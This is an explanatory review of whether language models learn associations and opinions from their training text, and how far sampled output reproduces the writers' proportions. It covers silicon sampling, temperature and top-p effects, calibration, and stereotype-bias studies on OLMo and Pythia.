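# Whether language models learn associations and opinions from text, and how far their sampled output reproduces the population that wrote it

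## The assumption, and what it would mean for it to be true

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Developers train these models on large collections of writing, mostly from the web, which reflect their authors' tastes and prejudices. Researchers have often assumed that models learn these tastes and prejudices. If they do, running a model many times on the same opening words might work like a poll of the people who wrote its training text.

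Some companies already apply this idea by asking AI systems to predict how people would answer survey questions. Researchers call this silicon sampling. The model is given descriptions of people and answers in their place. The Pew Research Center, a large US polling organisation, does not simulate public opinion this way, its vice president Courtney Kennedy said in May 2026 (reported by the news site FingerLakes1 in *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy*, 2026).

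### How a language model produces text

Models work with tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers, puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given some text, the model computes each token's probability of coming next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a simplified example with only four candidate words. After "So long and thanks for", "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

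Training determines these numbers. At each position in the training text, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that the writer actually used, then adjusts the model to make that token more probable. Nobody labels the text or explains what a professor is. But Jurafsky and Martin point out that if the text often continues "The professor said that" with "he", the model might learn to associate professors only with male pronouns. The assumption about opinions extends this from pronouns to whatever else people write about. Barolo gives a current version of it, in which patterns that are overrepresented in the training data become overrepresented in the output. This claim gives the direction of the effect but doesn't specify its size.

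A model that has had only this training is called a base model, a term also used in *Position* (2025), a paper on testing such models for reasoning. A base model continues text, so it may respond to an instruction by writing more text of the same kind. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen body of text, such as one website's reviews. Post-training is the later work that turns a base model into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book, divides post-training into instruction tuning, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Preference training makes the answers that human raters like far more probable, so an assistant's probabilities reflect its raters and developers as well as the people who wrote the original text.

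To generate text, software picks a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. One output produced this way is called a draw. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a temperature of 1 changes nothing. In the textbook example, which has four words, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and lowers that of "that" from 0.08 to 0.02. At 0.1, "all" has a probability of 0.95 and two of the words are close to zero, while at 10 the four are nearly equal. Barolo notes that users can no longer set the temperature on some commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.

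### Where the assumption comes from

In *Mining Insights from Large-Scale Corpora Using Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Palakodety, KhudaBukhsh and Carbonell (2020) made an early attempt to read public opinion from a model, using the 2019 Indian general election. They collected 6.2 million comments on Indian news videos from the 100 days before the results. On the English comments, they fine-tuned BERT, a model that fills in a missing word from the words on both sides of it. They then gave it sentences such as "Vote for ___" and "___ will win" and read the probabilities directly, without sampling. The ruling party, the BJP, had a higher probability than the opposition Congress party. This agreed with most exit polls and with the outcome.

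The model had done more than memorise a slogan. Palakodety and colleagues deleted every comment containing "vote for Modi" and fine-tuned again. "Modi", the prime minister's name, still had a probability of about 0.10 in that blank, against 0.004 for "Rahul", the first name of his rival Rahul Gandhi. With the full set of comments, the probabilities were 0.23 and 0.0065, a ratio of 36 to 1. These probabilities rank the candidates but don't estimate how many people would vote for each, and the comparison with polls covered only the ranking.

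The polling analogy comes from Feldman, Tiwari and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing COVID-19 Tweets with Transformer-based Language Models*. They fine-tuned three copies of GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI, on tweets that used different names for the virus, and generated 1,000 continuations of each prompt with each copy. They compared this to finding out what a population knows "by surveying a random sample" of its members. One reason they studied synthetic tweets was that real tweets containing a particular phrase can be scarce. In about 18 million real tweets, "Dr. Fauci is a" appeared 427 times and "For the pandemic, we blame" never appeared, whereas a model can complete either phrase as many times as the analyst likes.

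A year later, Feldman, Foulds and colleagues (2022) repeated the analogy in *Polling Latent Opinions*, this time describing the method as "calling a random sample". They applied it to restaurant reviews, where star ratings provide a known answer to compare against. Neither paper treats the analogy as exact. The 2021 paper says polling a model is very different from real polling, partly because a small change to the prompt, such as "Dr. Fauci is" instead of "Dr. Fauci is a", can change the results considerably.

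*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gave the assumption its usual name, "algorithmic fidelity". The paper defines this as the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social context in a model mirror those in a range of human groups. They argue that a model holds many distributions of answers, and that a suitable description of a person in the prompt brings out the one for that person's group. They tested this on GPT-3 with US political surveys. They also listed four criteria for fidelity, but set no numerical threshold for any of them. Two of the criteria are that readers cannot tell the model's text from human text, and that the model's answers show the same links between ideas, demographics and behaviour as people's answers do. *Framework-Based Qualitative Analysis of Free Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) observes that without high fidelity,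 inferences from a model's answers to real people are invalid.

### Learning an association and getting its proportions right

An example helps separate the things a model could get right. Suppose half the people in a town are under 40, and everyone has one drink at breakfast.

| | Under 40 | 40 and over | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Tea | 20% | 50% | 35% |
| Juice | 30% | 20% | 25% |

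The column for the whole town is the marginal distribution, the overall share of each answer. The column for each age group is a conditional distribution, the share of each answer within that group. A joint distribution describes how answers to several questions go together in the same person. If half the town also eats toast, the share who have both coffee and toast could be anything from zero to 40%, and you can't work out the figure from separate tallies of drinks and toast. Models can do well on single questions but still get the joint distribution wrong. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) compared whole sets of answers with those of real respondents, and in its main tests every model did worse than a baseline that picked each answer independently.

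A model trained on the town's online forum has learned an association if mentioning a person, group or thing raises the probability of certain words or traits. For example, "tea" should be more likely after "At breakfast my grandmother drinks" than after "At breakfast my teenage son drinks". The model has an opinion, in the sense used here, if its completions are consistently for or against something across many samples and many wordings, for instance if it completes "Tea is" and "A morning cup of tea tastes" with praise much more often than complaint. This doesn't imply that the model believes anything.

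A model can learn an association and still get the proportions wrong. If it answers "tea" for 90% of older people and 5% of younger ones, it has correctly learned which group prefers tea but greatly exaggerated the gap. Conversely, a model that returns 40% coffee, 35% tea and 25% juice whatever the person's age matches the town's marginal distribution exactly but has learned nothing about how preferences vary with age. A model that returns "coffee" on nearly every draw has identified the town's favourite drink but can't be used to estimate how many people prefer each option, a failure called collapse.

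Argyle and colleagues built their method on the difference between marginal and conditional distributions. A model's overall share of each vote is the sum, over all backgrounds, of P(V given B) × P(B), where V is a vote and B is a person's background. P(B) is skewed because the people who write on the internet don't represent the electorate. The researchers therefore took the backgrounds from a representative survey and used the model only to estimate P(V given B).

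In the breakfast example, if people under 40 write four-fifths of the forum, a model that has learned both age groups perfectly will give 46% coffee (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 30), 26% tea and 28% juice when the prompt doesn't mention age, putting juice ahead of tea. Prompting the model equally often as a younger and an older person restores the original 40% coffee, 35% tea and 25% juice. This reweighting corrects only the mix of people, not errors in what the model has learned about each age group.

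### From the public to a coded answer

A poll taken through a model depends on five steps, each of which can fail. Some members of the public write, and some of their writing enters the corpus, the text used to train the model. Training turns the corpus into probabilities, sampling turns the probabilities into text, and an analyst turns the text into countable answers. Survey researchers have long sorted their own errors in a similar way, into coverage, sampling, nonresponse, measurement and processing, as *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) summarises. *TED-On* (2019) extended that scheme to social media data, where errors can enter at every step between a population and a measurement.

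The training population is the people who wrote the training text, and they differ from the general public. A model could reproduce its training population perfectly and still misrepresent what the public thinks.

The corpus is not a fair sample of the writers, either. The Indian comments came from 1.5 million users, who averaged about four comments each, so frequent commenters counted for more. Palakodety and colleagues got similar results when they kept one random comment per user, though they could not rule out people with several accounts. They also trained only on the English comments, which were less than a third of the total.

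Training adds further distortions. A fine-tuned model keeps much of what it learned earlier. After fine-tuning on election comments, BERT still named the right birthplace in 38% of test sentences, compared with 40% before. Its probabilities therefore reflected both the views of Indian commenters and the books and Wikipedia articles from its original training, in an unknown ratio. Post-training shifts a model's probabilities further from those of the people who wrote its training text.

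Sampling can distort proportions that a model has learned correctly. If a model has the town's drinks exactly right at 40% coffee, 35% tea and 25% juice, and each answer is a single token, sampling at temperature 0.5 would produce about 46% coffee, 36% tea and 18% juice. At 0.1, the shares would be 79% coffee, 21% tea and less than 1% juice. At zero, every draw is coffee and the distribution of responses is lost, as Feldman and colleagues warned in 2022. Taking more draws does not help. With 1,000 draws, chance moves a 40% share by only about 1.5 percentage points, but the draws all come from one model and repeat its errors.

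Counting the answers can also lose information. Feldman and colleagues recorded the first noun or adjective after the prompt and used a separate program to label each synthetic tweet positive or negative. Under the first-noun rule, "Dr. Fauci is a dangerous man" becomes "man", which drops the opinion. The model can also complete a prompt in a sense the analyst didn't intend. In the third week of the Indian data, the probability of either party filling the blank in "___ will win" fell sharply, apparently because India and Pakistan were close to war and commenters were arguing about which country would win.

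*Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) treats the exact model version, question wording, option order, sampling settings, handling of refusals and rules for reading answers as a single protocol that determines the distribution under study. It also distinguishes the population from the survey that observes it. Surveys miss people and mismeasure answers, so when a model and a survey disagree, some of the error may lie in the survey. Agreement doesn't prove that every link between the population and the model's output held, because two errors in opposite directions can cancel.

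### Measuring the match

To say how far a model's proportions are off, one needs a measure that responds to proportions. Total variation (TV) distance does. Take the difference between the true share and the model's share for each answer, ignore the signs, add the differences up and halve the total:

TV = ½ × Σ |true share − model share|

The TV distance runs from 0, when the two sets of shares are identical, to 1, when no answer appears in both. Suppose the model gives 60% coffee, 30% tea and 10% juice, and the town gives 40%, 35% and 25%. The differences are 0.20, 0.05 and 0.15, which add up to 0.40, and the TV distance is half of that, 0.20. This means 20 of every 100 model answers would have to change for the model to match the town.

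Many studies instead report a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, with 1 for a perfect rising line. For the same shares it is about 0.95, even though the model has cut the juice drinkers from a quarter of the town to a tenth. The correlation is still 1 when a model exaggerates each share's distance from the average by the same factor. For example, a model that gave 60% coffee, 40% tea and no juice would correlate perfectly with the town, despite a TV distance of 0.25.

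The correlation can also be low when the shares nearly match. If the true shares are 34, 33 and 33 percent and the model's are 33, 33 and 34, the correlation is −0.5, although changing one answer in a hundred would make the shares match. Feldman and colleagues reported the match between real and generated star ratings as a Pearson correlation. A high value there is good evidence that the common ratings stayed common and the rare ones rare, but it doesn't establish that each rating had the right share.

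## What next-token training implies, in theory and in artificial languages

### Why matching the writers gives the lowest loss

Training adjusts a model to lower its average loss over the whole corpus. For each token in the training text, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.61 for 0.01, in units called nats.

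Suppose 100 people wrote "The mayor is a", and 55 continued with "hero" and 45 with "liar". A model that gives "hero" 55% and "liar" 45% has a loss of 0.60 nats on each of the 55 writers and 0.80 on each of the 45, an average of 0.69. A model that gives "hero" 99% and "liar" 1% has almost no loss on the 55 but 4.61 on each of the 45, so its average is 2.08, about three times as high. The average loss is lowest when the model gives "hero" 55%, the share of writers who chose it.

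This average is the cross-entropy, which *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) splits into two parts in the standard way:

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p ‖ q)

Here p is the writers' distribution and q is the model's. The first part, the entropy, depends only on how much the writers vary, so training cannot reduce it. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the extra loss from the difference between the two distributions. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. In the mayor example the entropy is 0.69, and the model that gave "hero" 99% has a divergence of 1.39.

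Next-token training works the same way whatever the words mean, so a model that learns to follow "the mayor" with "is" rather than "are" also learns how often people call the mayor a liar. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a model on the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews without their star ratings. The value of a single unit inside the model then predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive or negative. The model needed to track the reviewer's attitude to predict the reviewer's next words.

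However, the loss barely penalizes small errors in proportions. Giving "hero" 60% instead of 55% raises the average loss by only 0.005 nats. If 1% of writers held some view and the model gave it 0.5%, the loss would rise by 0.002 nats, on one phrase in a corpus of billions. The theory therefore doesn't predict how close a finished model will get to the right proportions.

### One model, many writers

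*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that when a corpus contains equal amounts of text from several people, the model with the lowest possible loss gives the average of their distributions. That average can change a lot with the wording of a prompt.

Suppose two communities write equally often about the mayor. The first writes "hero" 90% of the time and the second 20%, so with no other context "hero" should get a probability of 55%. Now suppose the prompt contains a slang word that is four times as common in the first community. Four in five texts with that word come from the first community, so the right probability for "hero" becomes 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%. The slang word shifts the prediction toward the first community even though the prompt mentions neither. This is one possible reason small changes in wording changed Feldman and colleagues' results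 on COVID-19 tweets so much.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) formalizes this idea. In its account, the model uses the prompt to infer a hidden "concept" behind the text, then predicts by averaging over the concepts that could have produced it.

Andreas tested the idea with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and a third believed both, even where they contradicted each other. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without author labels, and trained a small model on them. Of the articles the model then produced, 31% fitted the first type of author, 33% the second and 36% only the third. The total variation distance from equal thirds is about 0.03. A simple classifier could also identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the model's internal state after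 five tokens. When Andreas set the internal state to the average for the first type, 89% of the output fitted that type.

This setup is the best case for the polling analogy because it has three well-defined types of author in equal numbers and a language of bare statements. Andreas notes that real models infer their authors less reliably and sometimes produce contradictory statements within one document. He also argues that a model trained on people who disagree has no beliefs of its own, only those of whichever author the context implies.

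### Calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that base models should be calibrated in a similar sense. They consider all the texts to which a model gives more than some threshold probability, and compare how often the model produces them with how often they appear in the training data. If the two frequencies differ, multiplying the probabilities of all those texts by one constant, and then rescaling all probabilities to add up to 1, would lower the loss. Training should already have made this simple correction in any model flexible enough to allow it. The paper reprints OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it.

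Multiple-choice answers are single tokens, but a poll conducted through a model usually counts answers by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether models are still calibrated when answers are grouped this way. They drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, with models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and small ones were about as well calibrated as large ones.

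Models were often poorly calibrated after post-training, which tended to make them overconfident and can lead to collapse. In one family built on Mistral 7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a version further trained on preferences. This fits the theory, since fine-tuning on examples uses the same loss as the original training and preference training does not. Base models also lost their calibration on mathematics when they reasoned step by step. Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation is that to be calibrated, a model must be able to predict its own spread of answers before it starts writing, which it can't do on a hard problem.

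Calibration is weaker than having the right proportions. A model that gave "hero" 55% whichever community was writing would be perfectly calibrated, like the model in the breakfast example that ignored people's ages. Kalai and colleagues similarly describe a model that gives every text the same probability and passes their test without having learned anything about the language. Nakkiran's questions have right answers, so a calibrated 70% means that the model is right on 70% of such questions, not that 70% of writers gave that answer.

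*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a calibrated model makes up arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, at a rate close to the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof covers facts that follow no pattern, so the 20% doesn't carry over to opinions, which do follow patterns. But a model can make up opinions too. It will complete a phrase that never appears in its corpus, such as Feldman and colleagues' "For the pandemic, we blame", by generalising from other text, and the result may look like a poll on a question that nobody in the corpus answered.

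### Training text that contradicts itself

A more direct test is to train a model on conflicting claims in known proportions and see whether it reproduces them. Krestnikov (2026) did this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, using 5,000 mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the corpus, the wrong solutions to each type of problem all followed the same false rule. Models of 3.5 million to 86 million parameters then split their probability almost evenly between the correct and wrong solutions, with the correct one getting 47% to 49% when the two were equally long. Further runs with models of up to 3.08 billion parameters, tested on new problems, gave 49% to 51%.

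The result changed when the wrong solutions contained random errors instead. The 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, although correct solutions still made up only half the text. With four wrong solutions for every correct one, the correct solution got 36% of the probability, compared with its 20% share of the text. Smaller models showed no preference for correct solutions in the main experiment, partly because they assigned some probability to solutions that never appeared in training.

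If this carries over to opinions, a minority that consistently makes the same argument should keep its share, while idiosyncratic views might lose some of theirs to common ones. It may well not carry over, since the models were small and the texts were derivations rather than opinions. Krestnikov also varied how much of the text followed the consistent false rule. When 60% did, a small model gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of problems, and when 80% did, it did so in 90%. These figures count only which solution was more probable, so they show that the model followed the majority but not that it gave each side a probability in proportion to its share of the text.

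They also show that comparing a correct answer with a single wrong one can overstate a model's preference for correct answers. With random errors, the 86-million-parameter model preferred the correct solution to the specific wrong one in the corpus 87% of the time, but the probability of error was split over many possible wrong solutions, so each had only a small share. Comparing "hero" with "liar" would likewise understate criticism of the mayor if critics also wrote "crook", "fraud" and "cheat".

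Fine-tuning existing models gives similar results. In *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), four models were fine-tuned on pairs of biographies that contradicted each other. Their average probabilities for the two versions of a fact were nearly equal, at 0.43 and 0.41 for GPT-2 XL and 0.37 and 0.37 for Qwen3 4B. When there was no conflict, the models gave the single version a probability of 0.60 to 0.66. With or without a conflict, a good part of the probability went to words that were in neither biography.

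In all these experiments, the competing claims made up a large part of the training text. A small community's writing may be a tiny fraction of a web corpus, and a model can learn almost nothing from it instead of learning in proportion to its share. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing from the biographies when they made up 30% of the mix or less, but about 80% of their facts at 40%. Longer training barely helped. A model with 70 million parameters still recalled almost nothing at a 20% share after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

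Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A small model lowers its loss more by using its capacity on web text, so it learns almost none of the biographies until they are common enough that storing them lowers the loss more. Larger models have lower thresholds. The test required the model to reproduce exact birth dates and employers for hundreds of thousands of people, which takes far more capacity than learning a general lean for or against something. Still, the result shows that a model can learn almost nothing from a source, rather than representing it in proportion to its share of the training data.

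### A language with known probabilities

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so nobody can directly check a model's estimate of it. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided this problem by making an artificial language. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language, which let them calculate the exact probability of any sentence. They then trained new models on 1 million sentences from this language and tested them on 500,000 others.

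The new models gave most of the test sentences too little probability. Some shortfall is unavoidable, because on text drawn from the true distribution the average shortfall in log probability equals the divergence in the formula above, which is positive for any imperfect model. But the shortfall also grew as sentences got rarer, which the formula doesn't imply. Rare sentences are often long, so small errors on each token add up, but the shortfall on long sentences was larger than this would produce.

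The models had trouble generalising to new sentences. After about five passes through the training data, one model had almost exactly the right probabilities for the sentences it had trained on, including rare ones, but still underestimated the probabilities of new ones. LeBrun and colleagues trained models on as many as 30 million sentences, and the error shrank with more data at first, then levelled off. Starting from a GPT-2 already trained on real English didn't remove the error either.

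To find where the missing probability had gone, the researchers made up to 30 random changes to each test sentence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. The model gave much of this garbled text too much probability, so the missing probability had gone there rather than to the common sentences. The model was spreading its probability too evenly, the opposite of collapse. The error was worse for languages with lower entropy, where fewer sentences carry most of the probability. The researchers caution that real languages probably have more structure than their artificial one, which might change the results.

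LeBrun and colleagues didn't measure opinions, so their results don't establish that models underestimate minority views. A rare sentence need not express a rare opinion, because almost every long sentence is rare, including those that express the majority's view. If a model halves the probability of every sentence on both sides, the ratio between the sides stays the same. The minority's share falls only if its sentences lose a larger fraction of their probability than the majority's. Suppose the true split is 90 to 10, and the majority's sentences lose a tenth of their probability while the minority's lose three-tenths. Once the analyst discards the garbled output, the split is about 92 to 8. This could well happen if the minority also writes in an unusual way.

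Errors accumulate when a model writes a long text, because it takes its own slightly wrong output as input, as *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* shows that even a small average loss guarantees little about long outputs in the worst case. The theory therefore gives more reason to trust the proportions of one-word answers than those of essays.

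### What sampling does to a split

A low temperature favours the most common answer, as in the breakfast example. Sampling at temperature T amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The table shows the effect on three splits of probability between two one-token answers.

| Temperature | 55/45 split | 70/30 split | 95/5 split |
|---|---|---|---|
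| 1 | 55/45 | 70/30 | 95/5 |
| 0.7 | 57/43 | 77/23 | 98.5/1.5 |
| 0.5 | 60/40 | 84/16 | 99.7/0.3 |
| 0 | 100/0 | 100/0 | 100/0 |

Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 reduces small minorities proportionally more than large ones. A 5% minority loses more than two-thirds of its share, while a 45% minority keeps nearly all of it.

Sampling at low temperature is an advantage for some purposes. Zhang and colleagues trained models on chess games between players rated no higher than 1000, and close to temperature zero the models played at a rating of about 1500. Weak players make different blunders, so the most common move is often better than the move any one of them would choose. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) calls this a "wisdom of the crowd" effect and notes that it depends on the players' errors being uncorrelated. Low temperature is a problem for polling because it removes the differences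 between people that a poll is meant to measure.

Many systems also cut off unlikely tokens before sampling. A common method, top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and p is 0.85. The first two add up to 95%, so the software drops the third and rescales the others to 74% and 26%. The third answer then never appears, however many samples are drawn.

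The order of the two steps also matters because temperature changes the probabilities that top-p adds up, as *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) explains. With the same three answers and a temperature of 0.5, applying top-p first gives 89%, 11% and zero. Applying temperature first raises the top answer to 88%, which is already above the 85% threshold, so top-p removes the other two.

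Temperature rescales the probabilities of individual tokens, so lowering it can turn a majority opinion into a minority one in the output. Suppose 60% of writers admire the mayor and write "hero", "saint" or "legend" equally often, while the other 40% all write "liar". At temperature 1, a model that has learned these frequencies produces a favourable word 60% of the time. At 0.5, this falls to 43%, because each compliment is less common than "liar" and so loses probability to it, and at zero the model always produces "liar".

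## Comparing training text with what the model says

Models trained on invented corpora can reproduce the proportions in their text, but real training text is far messier. Researchers study what models learn from it by counting associations or opinions in a corpus and then looking for the same ones in the model. Most companies keep their training corpora private, so these studies rely mainly on open models such as OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI.

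### From word counts to language models

The first evidence that word statistics alone carry human-like associations came from word embeddings. This older technique represents each word as a list of numbers computed from the words that tend to appear near it. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) found that in embeddings of web text, flower names were closer to pleasant words than insect names were, and names typical of white Americans were closer to pleasant words than names typical of Black Americans. Psychologists had measured the same associations in people. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) made embeddings from the text of successive decades and found that the link between women and particular occupations changed along with the share of women in those occupations.

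Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how language models pick up such associations in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*. They tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training, on pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair fits a stereotype and the other goes against it, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". The researchers calculated the probability of each sentence, adjusted for its length, and counted how often the stereotypical one was more probable, without asking the model any questions. Their two test sets, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, contain 1,677 and 2,106 examples.

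To measure the same associations in the corpus, they used pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often two words appear together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v))]

P(u) and P(v) are the frequencies of the two words, and P(u, v) is the frequency with which they appear within 40 words of each other. Suppose "lazy" would appear near "Italy" 10 times in a corpus by chance alone, but actually does so 40 times. The ratio is 4, so the PMI is log₂ 4 = 2. If "diligent" appears near "Italy" as often as expected by chance, its PMI is 0. The difference between the two PMIs, 2 − 0 = 2, is how much the corpus favours the stereotype. PMI ignores meaning, so "Nobody in Italy is lazy" raises the figure as much as a sentence that states the stereotype.

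For each checkpoint, Yahia and colleagues calculated a rank correlation between this difference in PMI and the model's choice of sentence, controlling for word frequency and sentence length. There was no positive correlation at the start of training. From step 2,000 on, after about 4 billion tokens, the correlation was significantly positive on both test sets for both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, which have about a billion parameters each. It remained positive through OLMo's post-training, and was also positive for most types of stereotype when each was considered separately.

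The paper plots the size of this correlation but gives no figures for it. With around 2,000 examples, even a correlation of 0.05 is significant, so this one could be significant but small. The analysis also scores each choice as 0 or 1, so a model that makes "lazy" 1.1 times as probable as "diligent" gets the same score as one that makes it 50 times as probable. The correlation is good evidence that the models learned associations from their text, but it doesn't show whether they learned them in the right proportions.

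### When the associations appear

OLMo 2 1B chose the stereotypical sentence in 46% of CrowS-Pairs examples before training, 55% after 10,000 steps, 58% after 130,000 and 60% at the end of pretraining (the initial training on a large general corpus). The finished assistant also scored 60%. Yahia and colleagues conclude that the model acquired its bias within the first 130,000 steps, which is 6.8% of pretraining, or about 270 billion tokens.

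Across 40 pretraining checkpoints, the model's CrowS-Pairs score had a correlation of 0.90 with its performance at predicting the last word of a passage. The researchers suggest that stereotypes are simply common word combinations, which a model learns along with the rest of the language. This is plausible, but any two quantities that rise steeply early in training and then level off will correlate strongly. The correlation with PMI is better evidence because it compares sentence pairs within a single checkpoint.

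Untrained models don't start at a score of 50%, so 50% isn't a neutral baseline. Before training, OLMo 2 1B chose the stereotypical sentence in only 21% of the religion pairs, presumably because of how the sentences happened to split into tokens. By the end of pretraining the figure was 43%, which seems to show a lean against the stereotypes if 50% is taken as neutral, even though the model had moved a long way towards them.

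Part of the preference may also be unrelated to the group in the sentence. In another experiment, Yahia and colleagues added random noise to the model's representation of the group word, such as "Italy", to stop the model from using it. In OLMo 2 1B before post-training, this removed about 40% of the average preference for the stereotypical sentence on gender examples, and about half on race and profession. The rest could come from traces of the group word that survived the noise, or from the stereotypical word being more probable in that sentence whichever group the sentence is about.

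Restoring the original internal state at the group word recovered 58% to 76% of the lost preference. A state copied from the base model worked about as well in the assistant as the assistant's own state did, and vice versa. Post-training therefore kept these associations in much the same form, though it often spoils calibration.

An association in a model's probabilities may not show up in its answers. On multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 2 7B often favoured a particular answer letter regardless of the question. This may be why their bias scores on that test were near zero, although the same models preferred stereotypical sentences in the other tests.

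### Changing the seed and the sources

Some of the associations a model appears to have learned from its training text are due to chance. Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters, trained on the same text but with different random seeds, which set the model's starting weights and the order of the text. Their overall CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%, and their scores on the 72 examples about physical appearance ranged from 46% to 65%. An analyst with only one of these models could conclude that it leaned toward or away from stereotypes, depending on the seed rather than on the people who wrote the text.

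The researchers also compared 25 models with about a billion parameters, each trained on a different selection of text. Five were trained on versions of Dolma 1.7, an open corpus. The table gives the percentage of examples in which each model preferred the stereotype. Flan, one of the sources removed from Dolma, is a collection of tasks with instructions.

| Training text | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
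|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | 56.2% | 61.0% |
| Without Reddit | 56.3% | 60.4% |
| Without Flan | 55.3% | 61.4% |
| Without code | 57.1% | 61.6% |
| Without mathematics and code | 56.5% | 61.6% |

No removal changed either score by as much as one percentage point. The standard deviation between seeds in the smaller Pythia models was 1.2 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.8 on StereoSet, so changes of this size could be due to chance, especially as there was only one seed for each selection of text. Removing Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions.

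What people write on Reddit may still affect the model. If the same stereotypes appear throughout the rest of the corpus, a model can learn them from the other sources. The experiment measures what Reddit adds to those sources, which may be much less than a model would learn from Reddit alone.

Filtering documents by quality sometimes had a larger effect. Training only on the 3% of a web corpus that a classifier rated most educational lowered the CrowS-Pairs score from 59.2% to 52.0%, but lowered the StereoSet score only from 61.9% to 60.0%. Another filter, which kept the top 10% of documents, raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 points for another.

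Models trained on Dolma or on another web corpus, DCLM-Baseline, scored 61.0% and 61.9% on StereoSet, while a model trained on a quarter Dolma and three-quarters DCLM-Baseline scored 63.5%. If the score simply followed each source's share, the mixture would score between the two. Each mixture had only one seed, so it isn't clear whether this is a real effect.

### When the counts and the model disagree

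*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) reports that ClinicalBERT's associations mostly contradict its corpus. ClinicalBERT is a version of BERT further trained on hospital notes. Soetan took 98 sentences from such notes, inserted descriptions such as "Black female", and measured how the model's probabilities for words like "refused" changed. Of 32 significant differences from the results for white men, 21 were in the opposite direction to the differences in the notes' word counts. For example, notes on Black patients used "refused" 15.4 times per 10,000 words, compared with 7.8 for white patients, but the model gave the word a lower probability for a Black woman than for a white man.

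This is weak evidence that the model invented its associations. The paper lists only 17 of the 32 significant differences. Its word counts also seem to come from very little text. Every rate for Asian patients is a multiple of 4.76 per 10,000 words, the rate for one occurrence in 2,100 words.

A more basic problem is that Soetan sorted the notes by the race listed in hospital records, whereas ClinicalBERT learned only from the words in the notes. If doctors rarely mentioned a patient's race near the word "refused", the model had little chance to learn a link between them, however often the word appeared in notes on Black patients. PMI avoids this problem because it counts words that appear near each other. Similarly, the opinions in a group's writing can shape a model's answers about that group only if something in the text indicates which group wrote it.

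### Counting political opinions

Opinions are harder to count than pairs of words, because a document can support a policy without using any particular phrase. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify large samples of documents from the training data of OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose pretraining corpora have little or no overlap.

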